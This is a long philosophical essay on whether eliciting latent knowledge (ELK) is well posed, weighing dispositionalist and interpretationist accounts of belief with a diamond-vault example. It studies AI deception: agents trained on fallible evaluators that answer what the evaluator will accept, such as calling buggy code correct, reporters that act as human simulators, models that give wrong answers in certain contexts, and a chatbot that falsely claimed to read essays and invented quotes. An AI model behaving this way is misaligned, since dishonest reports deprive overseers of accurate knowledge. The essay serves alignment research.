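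1. To believe that the diamond has gone is to be disposed to speak, act and react in the ways typical of that belief.
2. ELK concerns a predictor that is not disposed to report that the diamond has gone, and that forecasts the same footage as it would if the diamond were safe.
3. Therefore the predictor doesn't believe that the diamond has gone, and a reporter that answers "it is safe" isn't hiding anything.

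The second premise combines two claims. The predictor isn't disposed to report the theft, but before anyone adds a reporter it isn't disposed to report anything else either, so the lack of a report is no more evidence against this belief than against any other. The forecast for this plan would also be the same if the diamond were safe, but the forecasts for slightly different plans would not be. If the plan continued with a jeweller's visit, or if someone dropped the stone, the predictor would forecast different videos for a diamond and for a glass copy. On Schwitzgebel's account, whether the predictor has the belief depends on the whole cluster of its dispositions, including its dispositions to make these other forecasts.

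Treating beliefs as dispositions does narrow the problem. Suppose the predictor registers a fact that would not affect its forecasts for any footage or plan. A representationalist can say that it has a belief about that fact, provided that the state has the right role, but a dispositionalist who looks only at forecasts can't. On this dispositionalist view, Flint's worry about a vacuum cleaner that models human psychology but never uses the model falls outside ELK, unless it would use the model in some circumstances. This hardly matters for the diamond, because almost any physical object would show up on camera under some plan.

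### Glasses in packing

An object can have a disposition without ever showing it. A glass that nobody strikes is still fragile, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes dispositions as seeming mysterious in a way that size and shape do not. Most philosophers now reject the obvious analysis, that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. A glass packed in thick foam wouldn't break if struck, but it is still fragile. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition.

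The predictor might be like the packed glass. It might be disposed to report that the diamond is gone but have no way to do so, or later training might have trained it to say what people expect. Schwitzgebel's account allows for this. His character Joe believes there is beer in the fridge but won't admit it to a guest, because he is stingy or because speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel calls these excusing conditions. They don't count against the belief, because Joe departs from the stereotype only in a narrow range of circumstances. Without the bomb, he would behave like anyone else who believes there is beer in the fridge.

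The reply to the collapse argument treats ELK as the problem of removing a mask from a disposition. This makes sense only if we can tell removing a mask from other changes, such as changing the disposition itself. With a glass packed in foam, we know what counts as unpacking it, and we know that the foam doesn't alter the glass. With a network, the supposed unmasking is usually done by more training, which may also change the disposition.

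David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* begins by noting that dispositions come and go, and that we can cause them to. Glass-blowers, for example, reheat a new joint to make it less fragile. A "finkish" disposition is one that the test itself adds or removes. In a case of Lewis's that *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* retells, a sorcerer protects a fragile glass by making it sturdy the moment somebody is about to strike it. He can also make a sturdy glass fragile just as the hammer comes down, so that it breaks even though it wasn't fragile until the test began.

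Training could create or remove the belief it is meant to elicit. Suppose a predictor forecasts by simple associations and has no view about where the diamond is. Developers then train the entire network to answer questions about the diamond, and it learns to track the diamond in the process. The answers may be correct and useful, but they don't report anything the original predictor believed. Now suppose instead that the original did track the diamond, and training on people's labels teaches the network to track what people would think. ARC's formal goal gives no protection against the first case but some against the second, because the modified system has to forecast about as well as the original when nobody asks it anything.

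Lewis's remedy was, roughly, to ask what the object would do if it kept the properties it had before the test. According to *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, this handles the sorcerer but not masking, since a glass packed in foam keeps all its properties and still doesn't break when struck. The equivalent in machine learning is to freeze the predictor's weights and train only the reporter, so that any answer depends on what the predictor was already computing.

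### Uncovering a belief or making one

Freezing the predictor's weights does not settle what it believes, because the answer comes from the predictor and the reporter together. The combined system outputs that the diamond is gone if the reporter is the direct translator, and that it is safe if the reporter is the human simulator. The predictor is therefore disposed to yield either answer, depending on the reporter, and it had both dispositions before anyone built either reporter. Similarly, a glass breaks under a hammer and survives a feather, but we can call it fragile because we agree on roughly what kind of blow counts. We have no standard reporter against which to judge the others.

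We can avoid this problem by looking at the dispositions that don't involve reporters. Suppose a woman who can't speak or write learns sign language, and one of the first things she signs is that there is beer in the fridge. The lessons gave her the disposition to sign this, but she already had the belief, because she was already going to the fridge whenever she wanted a beer, and her new answers fit that behavior.

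The same test works for the predictor. Suppose the jeweller rejects 99 percent of fakes and, by mistake, 1 percent of real diamonds. The developers take a plan that ends with a stone on the pedestal and add a visit from the jeweller. The predictor forecasts with probability 0.97 that he will reject the stone. If *f* is the probability that the stone is a fake, then 0.99*f* + 0.01(1 − *f*) = 0.97, so *f* is about 0.98. A reporter that calls the stone real therefore contradicts the predictor's forecasts, which would imply that the stone is probably a fake even if the developers had never trained a reporter. In cases like this a dispositionalist can accept the third assumption, because the forecasts fix the content of the belief, and a reporter uncovers that belief if its answers fit the forecasts.

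If beliefs are dispositions, the problem is well posed only if those dispositions largely agree. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a single underlying belief state could account for a language model's different outputs, so that some of them predict others. It reports that attributing beliefs can be a useful abstraction, but leaves open whether such a state deserves the name "belief", noting that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that it does. For a dispositionalist, though, having a belief is mostly a matter of showing this pattern in behaviour.

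The jeweller test depends on what the predictor expects of jewellers. If it expects that the thief has bribed the jeweller to reject every stone, the figure of 0.97 is no evidence of whether this one is real. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised this general difficulty against behavioural accounts of belief in 1957. For example, Geronimo's belief that his aunt's train arrives in twenty-five minutes disposes him to go to the station only if he wants to meet her and knows the way. The developers can add more tests, such as dropping the stone or opening the thief's pack, until the forecasts all fit only one account of where the diamond is. They would then be choosing among whole sets of beliefs, which is close to what an interpretationist does.

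The owner has greater trouble deciding which tests count. A clever plan may fool a hypothetical jeweller just as it may fool a sensor, and the predictor will then forecast that he accepts the stone. We judge whether a glass is fragile by what would happen to it out of its packing, and we should likewise ask what the predictor would forecast if nothing interfered with the inspection. But the owner can't tell which inspections are free of interference, which is why the owner wanted a reporter in the first place. Schwitzgebel considered whether any general principle separates an excused failure to act on a belief from a real lack of it, and found nothing better than a practised sense of the subject. No one has such a sense for plans beyond human understanding. So the forecasts the predictor would make can settle what it believes even if the owner has no way to find the ones that matter.

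Some predictors might also be like Ellen. Christiano and colleagues allow that a real predictor may use different kinds of models for different situations. Suppose it forecasts that a jeweller would reject the stone but also that the stone would survive a hammer that shatters glass, and it has nothing like a theory of eccentric jewellers to reconcile the two. On Schwitzgebel's view, it neither believes nor fails to believe that the stone is a fake. Averaging the forecasts into a probability of one half would misdescribe it, as it would Geraldine. ARC would probably not count either answer as a failure of the reporter, since the predictor doesn't "know" either to be worse.

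### Honesty, defined from behaviour

Friedl and colleagues give the most complete account of ELK in terms of behaviour. They describe a situation with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal Bayes net in which some variables are decisions and at least one is a utility, the score that the decisions receive. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent can see that variable when it decides. In their weather example, the agent sees the weather report and a question about one variable, and its decision is the value it gives as an answer. Nobody measures sunshine, so it is latent for both the agent and its developers, and the developers' feedback can't depend on it directly.

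They define an agent as a map from situations to policies. A situation is a "distributional shift", a change in how some of the variables behave. For instance, the temperatures might come from a hotter country, with a mean of 20 degrees instead of 10. A policy specifies how the agent answers each question given each report. The map covers how the agent would behave in every situation, including ones that never arise, so it is very close to what a dispositionalist means by a full set of dispositions.

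Honesty also depends on the agent's subjective model, which has the same variables as the true diagram but may get the causal relations or the probabilities wrong. An answer is honest if no other value of the variable is more probable according to the subjective model, given what the agent observes. An agent that gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, rain 0.2 and fog 0.2 is honest if it answers "sunshine". Friedl and colleagues also describe a football referee who wrongly suspects that his linesmen have taken bribes, and so disallows a goal that they correctly report as onside. His decision is false, but it is honest because it follows from his own model.

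They take a question about a variable as a request for the agent's best guess, while acknowledging other readings, such as a request for its degrees of confidence. On the best-guess reading, the honest answer depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. Suppose the subjective model gives the diamond a 0.4 chance of being on the pedestal, 0.3 of being in the thief's pack and 0.3 of being abroad. An honest agent would answer "on the pedestal" if asked where the diamond is, but "no" if asked whether it is on the pedestal, because the probability that it is elsewhere is 0.6. An owner would need to ask the second question to learn that the diamond is probably gone.

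### The two impossibility theorems

Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, an agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones if its observations determine the answer and it is capable enough. This gives some support to the natural hope that rewarding true answers will produce honest ones. The proof relies on Richens and Everitt's theorem that a sufficiently capable agent has a nearly correct causal model. When the errors in that model are small enough, the true value gets a probability above one half, so the agent's best guess is right.

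However, developers reward what they judge to be true. Friedl and colleagues add to the diagram an evaluator who rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. Suppose the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, meaning that in some training situation the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. By their Theorem 5.1, every agent that is optimal in that situation is dishonest.

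They use the example of an agent that judges whether code is correct, with a human engineer as the evaluator. The agent assigns probability 0.7 to the code having a bug and 0.9 to the engineer passing it. Answering "correct" earns an average reward of 0.9, and answering "buggy" earns 0.1. The optimal agent therefore answers "correct" even though it thinks the code probably has a bug. The proof uses the same reasoning.

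Theorem 5.2, the impossibility result itself, assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. An agent could aim to give the most probable answer or the answer that the evaluator will accept. These goals lead to the same answers throughout training but to different ones outside it, on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere is therefore optimal in training and dishonest later. A training strategy that does not distinguish among agents that are optimal in training may produce this one.

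The theorem depends mainly on the word "indifferent", which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, for all the developers know, the training algorithm could produce either agent. They then prove that a simulator is always among the candidates. The theorem would not apply to a training method shown to favour honest agents, for instance because they are simpler, so it affects ARC's search for such a method only by showing that rewards alone are not enough.

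### Whether a dispositionalist can accept the definition

Friedl and colleagues say they want to avoid controversy about AI belief. But they define an agent as only a map from situations to policies, while its honesty also depends on the subjective model. A dispositionalist will ask where the subjective model comes from, since only dispositions should determine it.

Suppose a weather agent also receives satellite pictures, while its evaluator judges sunshine by temperature alone. On a hot, overcast day, the agent answers "sunny". The answer is dishonest if the agent knows from the pictures that the sky is overcast and is trying to match the evaluator. It is honest if the agent wrongly thinks that heat guarantees sunshine and is trying to tell the truth.

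If the evaluator had an instrument that records sunshine, the first agent would answer "overcast" and the second would still answer "sunny". Friedl and colleagues allow shifts that change which variables another variable depends on, so the answer in this situation is already part of the map. The honest and dishonest agents differ in their dispositions, even though the developers see the same answer from both on the day in question. The fallible evaluator masks this difference, and replacing it with an infallible one removes the mask.

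The developers can't do that for the cases they care about, because an infallible evaluator for hard questions would make ELK unnecessary. They could tell the system that they have one, but it might not believe them. They are in the same position as the owner with the jeweller. There is a fact about what the agent would say without the mask, but the people who need to know it can't create the conditions in which the agent would say it.

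A dispositionalist can accept the definition of honesty if the subjective model is a summary of the map. For agents that are optimal in every situation, the theorem by Richens and Everitt makes this plausible within its assumptions. Friedl and colleagues note that one of these is that we know what the agent is trying to achieve. For an agent that is optimal only in training, several subjective models may fit the map equally well, so the same answer can be honest according to one and dishonest according to another. A dispositionalist will say that nothing makes either model the agent's own. The definition also doesn't cover Geraldine, because it requires one model that yields a definite probability in each situation, and no single coherent model underlies both her denials at lunch and her suspicions at night.

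Schwitzgebel would add that an agent without feelings lacks much of what belief usually involves, but he could still use the definition. He compares asking which account of belief is really true to asking whether an ace is really the highest card, whatever the game. So developers who need accurate reports about a diamond can reasonably leave feelings out.

Friedl and colleagues list two further restrictions: the agent and the developers share the same set of variables, and each question refers unambiguously to one of them. They ask what it would mean, without the first restriction, to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. A dispositionalist can answer this better than they can, at least for plain questions. An agent with no variable for diamonds can still predict what a jeweller will say about the stone, what a hammer will do to it and what the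 police will find in the thief's pack. If those predictions all fit with the stone being a fake, then "it is a fake" is an honest answer, whatever the agent's variables are.

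## Whether the problem is well posed if beliefs are the best interpretation of behaviour

Interpretationists look for the whole set of beliefs and desires that makes the best sense of a system, rather than testing each belief against the dispositions that usually go with it. On this view, a reporter is right if its answers agree with the best interpretation of the predictor. ELK is then well posed if the best interpretation gives a definite answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and the answer doesn't depend on who is interpreting.

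### What makes an interpretation the best one

Donald Davidson's "Radical Interpretation" (1973) concerns someone who has to understand a stranger's language from scratch. The interpreter can observe, for example, that Kurt accepts the sentence "Es regnet" when it is raining near him. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson excludes detailed information about the speaker's beliefs and intentions from the evidence, so the interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe the resulting circle in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*. The interpreter has to know what Kurt believes to know what his sentences mean, and has to know what they mean to know what he believes. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that Kurt is mostly right and works out the meanings on that basis.

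Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter far more information. His interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, the workings of all his parts, and how he would behave if things were different. The task is to derive Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from these facts. Chalmers points out that AI researchers face a third version of the task, starting from the computational facts about a network. They can come close to knowing all of these, which nobody can do for a human brain. Lewis, though, was asking how the physical facts settle what Karl believes, not proposing a practical procedure. He presupposed that nothing else settles it, so if the physical facts leave a question about Karl's beliefs open, the question has no answer.

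Lewis listed six principles that an interpretation should satisfy as well as possible. Two of them apply even to a system without a language. According to the principle of charity, the interpretation should give Karl, the person being interpreted, the beliefs and desires he ought to have. According to the rationalization principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. The other four concern language. For example, Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a special reason to deceive or to keep a secret.

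In "True Believers" (1981), Daniel Dennett described a strategy for predicting behaviour that he called the intentional stance. We work out what a system ought to believe and want, given its situation and purposes, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Dennett held that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and across many situations. His "Real Patterns" (1991) answers the worry that such beliefs exist only in the interpreter's mind. Dennett argued that a pattern in some data is real, even if it has exceptions, if someone could use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing them item by item.

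Suppose the developers run the vault's predictor on 1,000 plans and note one yes-or-no detail of each forecast. Listing the details takes 1,000 bits. If an interpretation gets 950 of them right, the developers can record the interpretation and its 50 exceptions instead, and the exceptions take about 280 bits. The pattern is then real in Dennett's sense if the interpretation takes fewer than about 720 bits to state. A rival interpretation that gets only 800 right needs about 720 bits for its exceptions, so it saves at most about 280. Both patterns may be real, but the first is much better.

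### Gone, or still there?

Suppose a plan ends with a stone on the pedestal, in full view of the camera. On the "gone" interpretation, the predictor believes that a glass copy has replaced the diamond, while on the "still there" interpretation, it believes that the stone is the diamond. The forecast for this plan fits both interpretations, so the developers extend the plan in several ways and look at the new forecasts.

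| Added to the plan | What the predictor forecasts | What the "still there" interpretation has to add |
|---|---|---|
| A second camera films the back door | A man carries a small box to a van | The box holds something else |
| A guard opens the vault and weighs the stone | 25 grams, though the diamond weighs 35 | The scale is faulty |
| Police stop the van and open the box | A stone that scratches glass | The thief has a diamond of his own |

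The "gone" interpretation explains all three forecasts with one belief, plus ordinary beliefs about glass, scales and thieves that the predictor needs anyway. The "still there" interpretation can also fit them, but only by crediting the predictor with three odd beliefs, which the developers can check for in other cases. If the predictor forecasts a correct reading from the same scale on nights when nobody enters, a defender of "still there" has to say that the predictor expects the scale to fail only after a theft. Each new test is likely to require another such belief, so this interpretation soon becomes nearly as long as a list of the forecasts.

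In cases like this, ELK is well posed for an interpretationist, because the forecasts the predictor would make favour one interpretation before anyone builds a reporter. A reporter that calls the stone real is therefore wrong.

A third candidate interpretation, on which the predictor has beliefs only about what the cameras will show and none about diamonds, thieves or scales, is harder to dismiss. Interpreters of people face a similar problem. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson report the philosopher Robert Williams's objection that methods for deriving beliefs and desires from choices fail to exclude "bubble" interpretations, on which a person thinks it very unlikely that anything happens outside her immediate surroundings and doesn't care whether it does. Such an interpretation is absurd for a person, but less obviously so for the predictor, which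 was trained only on footage.

Dennett's test gives a reason to reject the camera-only interpretation. That interpretation fits every forecast because it amounts to a list of them, so it is no more compact than the forecasts themselves. It also gives us no way to derive the reading on the scale from the forecast about the van, whereas the belief that the diamond has gone connects the two.

But under Dennett's test, a system can also have beliefs that no reporter of ARC's kind could find. A lookup table built like Block's machine, with the same forecasts, would fit the "gone" interpretation equally well, so an interpretationist who goes only by behaviour would have to say that the table believes the diamond has gone. Lewis's evidence does include a system's inner workings, but neither charity nor rationalization, as he states them, requires the system to have a separate state for each belief.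 So if interpretationism is right, the question about the diamond can make sense even if the first of the five assumptions is false. The developers could still answer the question by running the extended plans and interpreting the forecasts, if they could find the right extensions.

### When no forecast separates them

Suppose the predictor would make the same forecasts for the diamond and for the copy, however anyone extended the plan. Or suppose its forecasts are mixed, so that the two interpretations have equally many exceptions. Dennett accepted that two interpretations might fit a system about equally well and still disagree, with no deeper fact to decide between them. If that happens here, nothing settles what the predictor believes about the diamond, so neither answer from a reporter would misreport its belief.

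Lewis's principle of charity might still break the tie, because it takes account of the evidence a system has received as well as its behaviour. Suppose the early footage shows the thief collecting an exact glass copy from a workshop. A reasonable viewer would suspect a swap. We could attribute the same suspicion to the predictor, even if none of its forecasts depended on it.

But we might then credit the predictor with conclusions it never drew. For example, we might say it knows the thief's plan just because it received footage of the plan in cipher. A predictor doesn't need to work out such conclusions if they never affect its forecasts. By ARC's criteria, a reporter that missed the conclusion wouldn't clearly have failed, because the last two of the seven marks require that the system benefit from tracking the fact.

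Lewis (1983) later conceded, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, that he had stated the problem "in an unduly individualistic way", as if Karl were a unique being. A predictor needn't be unique either, since the developers can train others by the same procedure. If a certain internal state normally leads such predictors to forecast that a stone will shatter or weigh too little, that is some reason to interpret it as "this is glass" even on a run where it doesn't affect the forecast. This helps only if the predictors share a recognizable state, so it again depends on the first assumption.

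### Charity and the human simulator

Charity might seem to make the human simulator the right reporter. Neither Davidson nor Lewis discusses such a case, but one can construct the argument from a simple version of their principle:

1. The best interpretation of a system is the one on which it agrees most with its interpreter.
2. The owner, who is interpreting the predictor, has watched the video and thinks that the diamond is safe.
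3. So on the best interpretation, the predictor also believes that the diamond is safe, and a human simulator reports its belief correctly.

If this were right, the predictor could never know more than the owner about anything. The content of its states would also depend on who was interpreting them, so the third assumption would be false. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that three people with different beliefs, desires and evidence would interpret the same woman differently, even if each interpreted her charitably.

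The argument goes wrong at the first step, even for crude charity. Lewis's crude version makes the subject's beliefs the same as ours only so far as the other constraints allow, and the predictor's forecasts are one of those constraints. It also applies to all of a system's beliefs together. On the "gone" interpretation in the table, the predictor disagrees with the owner about the diamond, while on the "still there" interpretation it agrees about the diamond but may disagree about the box, the scale and the thief's property. Counting disagreements therefore favours "gone", unless the owner is so sure the diamond is there that he would blame the scale too.

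Crude charity favours the simulator when the forecasts leave the matter open, but it can also err in the opposite direction. If the interpreter is someone who knows exactly where the diamond is, rather than the owner, crude charity credits the predictor with true beliefs wherever the forecasts permit, even when the predictor is mistaken. A direct translator is supposed to report those mistaken beliefs.

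McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objected to Davidson that if interpretation were inherently charitable, traditional sceptical worries about the external world and other minds wouldn't arise, which he thought absurd. The vault's owner could make a similar complaint. The owner needs to find out whether the predictor is badly wrong about the building, and a rule of interpretation shouldn't exclude that possibility in advance.

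Lewis preferred an improved version of charity that makes allowances for Karl's evidence. It requires that the same way of reasoning would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. We should even ascribe to Karl the errors we would have made in his place.

Richard Grandy made a similar proposal in 1973, which he called the principle of humanity. An interpretation should make the relations among a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings, rather than the beliefs themselves, as similar to ours as possible. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of Paul is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The only man who is really drinking a martini is out of sight in the garden, and he is a philosopher. Grandy thought it better to credit Paul with an understandable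 mistake about the man he can see than to make him right by taking him to be talking about the man in the garden.

In the vault example, under the principle of humanity, we interpret the predictor by considering what the owner would believe with its evidence, which includes much footage the owner has never seen. If thieves in that footage often left glass copies behind, the owner would suspect a copy too. This removes the advantage that crude charity gave the ordinary human simulator.

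The principle of humanity doesn't remove the advantage of the cleverer simulator that does the best possible inference with human concepts. On a strict reading, that reporter would satisfy the principle even when it misses an attack beyond human understanding, such as the one on the camera's memory, because its answer is what a person would conclude from the predictor's evidence.

Williams, who has also defended interpretationism, emphasises rationality instead of similarity to us. On his account, the correct interpretation makes a subject's beliefs reasonable given her evidence, and her actions reasonable given her beliefs and desires. "Reasonable" has to mean more than consistent, since a person who thinks the world is a bubble that stops at the end of the street might be perfectly consistent. His account excludes the bubble because nobody with ordinary evidence has good reason to believe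 in it.

On Williams's account, the predictor believes that the camera's memory is corrupt if its evidence supports that conclusion and its forecasts fit it, even if no person could have worked it out. In that case, both simulators are wrong. This seems the best version of interpretationism for ELK because it allows the predictor to know more than its interpreter.

We also need to appeal to rationality to exclude some interpretations that fit all the behaviour. Suppose a system bets on whether the stone is real, and always bets on a fake after a break-in. It could believe that the stone is a fake and want to win, or believe that the stone is real and want to lose. Its bets would be the same either way. The second interpretation is less plausible because a system that had seen a thousand break-ins would have little reason to believe the stone was real.

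Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that any interpretationist who relies on existing decision theory to derive beliefs and desires from choices faces one of three problems: the choices leave the correct interpretation open, the theory doesn't apply to ordinary agents, or it needs information that the interpreter can't have. Williams's standard may help with the first problem, but people still have to judge what is reasonable. Lewis anticipated the complaint that charity relies on our own opinion about what Karl ought to believe, and answered, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a fair reply about Karl, who is much like us, but when an attack is beyond human understanding, the interpreter has no opinion to go by. There may still be a fact about what the evidence supports, but the owner can't use it to check a reporter.

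### Interpreting language models

Language models produce a much richer record of behaviour than a predictor that only outputs video. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires by whether it predicts accurately, applies in many circumstances that we can specify independently, and is easy to use. The explanation that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy to use, but we have no independent way to tell when the apple has that desire. The explanation that a friend went to a café because she wanted coffee does better, because it also predicts that she won't want more after several cups.

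Interpretationists can use these criteria to say when an attribution of belief is mistaken. Someone might talk with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple rules, and become convinced that it had beliefs. But describing its rules would predict its failures better than attributing beliefs to it, so on this view the person would be wrong.

Lederman and Mahowald think there is a case for attributing beliefs to modern language models. If a model is told that Lu is a professor of French history, it may say that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. In principle we could explain this from the training data and the weights, but nobody could use such an explanation to make quick predictions. It is much easier to predict the model's answers by supposing that it believes that Lu is a professor and has general beliefs about professors. This can work even for invented answers: if the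 model says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put her office in Cambridge. If its answers about everything were radically inconsistent, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs.

Lederman and Mahowald also take models' use of new names as some evidence that models have intentions, in the undemanding sense that interpretationism gives the word. They stress that this sense requires neither consciousness nor any particular internal state for each belief. If someone asks for a story that gives a historical figure a new name, a model may call Robespierre "Marion Starlight". A "cultural technology" like a library passes on meanings that people gave to words, but the model can't have copied this use of the name from its training data. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to somebody.

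Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious about interpretationism than about representationalism. They argue that language models have internal states that represent the world, but they are less sure that the models behave stably enough for beliefs and desires to be the best explanation of what they do. Coding agents make plans, test them and revise them, which is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and intentions. But a user sets each agent's goals, a typical session begins with no memory of earlier ones, and a small change to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour.

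They consider this instability potentially the most serious threat, and suggest two responses to it. Each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or one stable agent may be trying to please the user throughout, and saying things that differ from what it believes.

The difference matters for eliciting knowledge because only the second response implies that the model is hiding something. The quirky models are again an example, since they answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob. It is simpler to interpret such a model as one agent that knows the sum and plays Bob than as two agents, one of which sincerely believes in Bob's contexts that 24 + 35 is 69. The single-agent interpretation explains the answers in both contexts with one extra rule for raising the first digit. If we accept it, a probe that finds 59 in Bob's contexts has found what the model believes.

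Goldstein and Levinstein do not decide whether models have beliefs and desires. They think the question will be easier to settle for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to models' internals but thinner behavioural evidence about models than about people.

### The case against attributing anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that the models have the intentions needed to give their outputs meaning. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, whether she means an animal or sports equipment depends on what she intends. They argue that every use of language needs such intentions, because the marks themselves could mean anything. The intentions can be implicit and needn't involve conscious thought about words.

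They then argue that language models lack even implicit ones. The software that prepares text for a model splits it into tokens that needn't be meaningful units, and gives "bat" the same number whichever kind of bat the text is about. Developers train the model only to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about the statistics of tokens. We find its output meaningful because we pretend that a competent speaker produced it, as we might with a sentence that an ant accidentally traced in the sand. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can gain knowledge by relying on it.

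The point about tokens is weaker than it looks. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, "bat" may enter the network as the same list of numbers every time, but each layer updates the list with information from the surrounding words. The point about training doesn't settle the matter either, since representing the world may be a good way to predict text about it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves describe implicit beliefs as internal units that correspond to things and whose properties vary systematically with those of the things. Researchers have reported structures of roughly this kind inside networks, such as a representation of an Othello board.

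An interpretationist's more basic reply is that how a system processes information doesn't by itself show that it lacks beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald argue that learning more about a model's mechanisms should no more undermine attributing beliefs to it than neuroscience undermines attributing beliefs to each other.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's most interesting argument is about English*, an imagined language with the same grammar and statistics as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English* would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so they conclude that models are sensitive to statistics and not to meaning. One could make the same argument about the vault. If developers had trained the predictor on footage of a convincing miniature, with a glass bead for a diamond, they might have produced an identical network. Interpretationists can answer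 that a system's surroundings and history are part of the evidence. Lewis's physical facts include Karl's history, and Davidson's interpreter looks at the weather around Kurt. On this view, one predictor has beliefs about the vault and the other has beliefs about the miniature, even though the networks are identical.

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) reply to sceptics about the meaning of chatbots' output without claiming that chatbots have beliefs or intentions. They describe a conversation in which ChatGPT assured the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading "every word" of her essays, although it hadn't retrieved them. It then quoted lines that she hadn't written. We can criticize these answers as false only if they have their ordinary meanings. Stone and Stojnić hold that human language also depends on social conventions and mechanical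 processing, and that what people say can differ from what they have in mind. On their view, it takes little for a chatbot's sentence to be meaningful, and calling it meaningful leaves open whether the chatbot means anything by it.

That separation helps with a loophole that radical interpretation would otherwise leave. Suppose a human simulator answers "The diamond is safe" whenever a person who saw the video would think so. An interpreter free to assign meanings could take the sentence to mean "A person would think that the diamond is safe". The simulator would then always be telling the truth, in a language that only looks like English. But if the conventions of English fix what the sentence means, regardless of what goes on inside the system, the sentence means that the diamond is safe, and it is false when the diamond is in the thief's van.

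## Why internal states may have no single correct translation

The conventions of English determine what a reporter's sentence means, but no conventions determine what the numbers inside the predictor mean, because nobody uses them to communicate. The fifth assumption is that these numbers still have one correct translation. Friedl and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of ELK by giving every variable a unique name.

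ARC's goal needs only agreement about plain questions, so an argument that content is indeterminate threatens ELK only if it yields two translations that would give the owner different answers. Haukioja (2017) lists W. V. Quine's argument about translation and Hilary Putnam's argument from logic among the three central arguments for indeterminate reference in analytic philosophy. In Quine's and Putnam's best-known examples, the rival translations would give the owner the same answers.

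### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist learning a language that no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so are its attached parts and a brief stage in its life. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after translating the speaker's word for "same". Someone who prefers "rabbit part" can translate that word as "belongs to the same animal as", and then every answer fits both translations. Quine concluded that nothing settles which translation is right.

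Suppose some of the predictor's internal values become active whenever it predicts that the diamond will be in the room. By Quine's reasoning, they could stand for the diamond, for its attached parts, or for a brief stage in its existence. The owner has no reason to care which of these they stand for, since the diamond's attached parts are on the pedestal exactly when the diamond is.

Quine also thought that two translations could disagree about whole sentences, at least those far removed from observation. Such a disagreement would matter to the owner, but the rabbit example doesn't illustrate it.

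### Swapping the diamond and the copy

In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) describes a more systematic reinterpretation, in which "cat" stands for dogs, "dog" stands for cats, and every other word is adjusted to compensate. Iseda (1997) notes in *Putnam's model theoretic argument* that Putnam worked this version out in the appendix to *Reason, Truth and History* (1981).

In the vault, suppose the diamond is in the thief's pack and a glass copy is on the pedestal. Make the diamond and the copy "partners", and let everything else be its own partner. Then reinterpret the words:

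1. "The diamond" now refers to the glass copy.
2. "Is on the pedestal" now applies to an object if its partner is on the pedestal.
3. So "The diamond is on the pedestal" is now true if the copy's partner is on the pedestal, and the copy's partner is the real diamond.
4. The real diamond is in the pack, so the sentence is false, as it was before.

The same adjustment works for any other word and any other way of pairing things up. No list of true sentences, however long, can show which interpretation is right. But this is harmless too, because both interpretations make the same sentences true, so the owner gets the same answers.

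Putnam's main argument in the paper leaves more undetermined. The standard axioms of set theory do not settle whether every set can be built by a certain step-by-step procedure. Putnam proves that one can interpret the whole language of science so that the statement that every set can be built this way is true and every physical measurement still comes out right. The mathematician Kurt Gödel thought the statement was false. Putnam replies that if only axioms and measurements pick out the intended interpretation, the statement has no definite truth value unless people adopt an axiom that decides it.

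Putnam extends the problem to minds. Some cognitive scientists hold that the brain computes in an inner language, "mentalese". A program for using mentalese refers only to what is inside the computer, so if understanding the symbols is just following the program, nothing connects them to definite things outside. The predictor is in this position. Its training footage corresponds to Putnam's measurements, and the footage may not settle what the owner wants to know.

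### Two hidden variables with the same forecasts

Recall the vault with two actions, *a* and *b*, whose predictor has a variable for tampering. A different hidden variable gives the same forecasts:

| | Tampering | Other variable |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after *a* | 0.9 | 0.944 |
| Probability after *b* | 0.1 | 0.041 |
| Chance that the camera shows a diamond if "yes" | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Chance that the camera shows a diamond if "no" | 0.2 | 0.25 |
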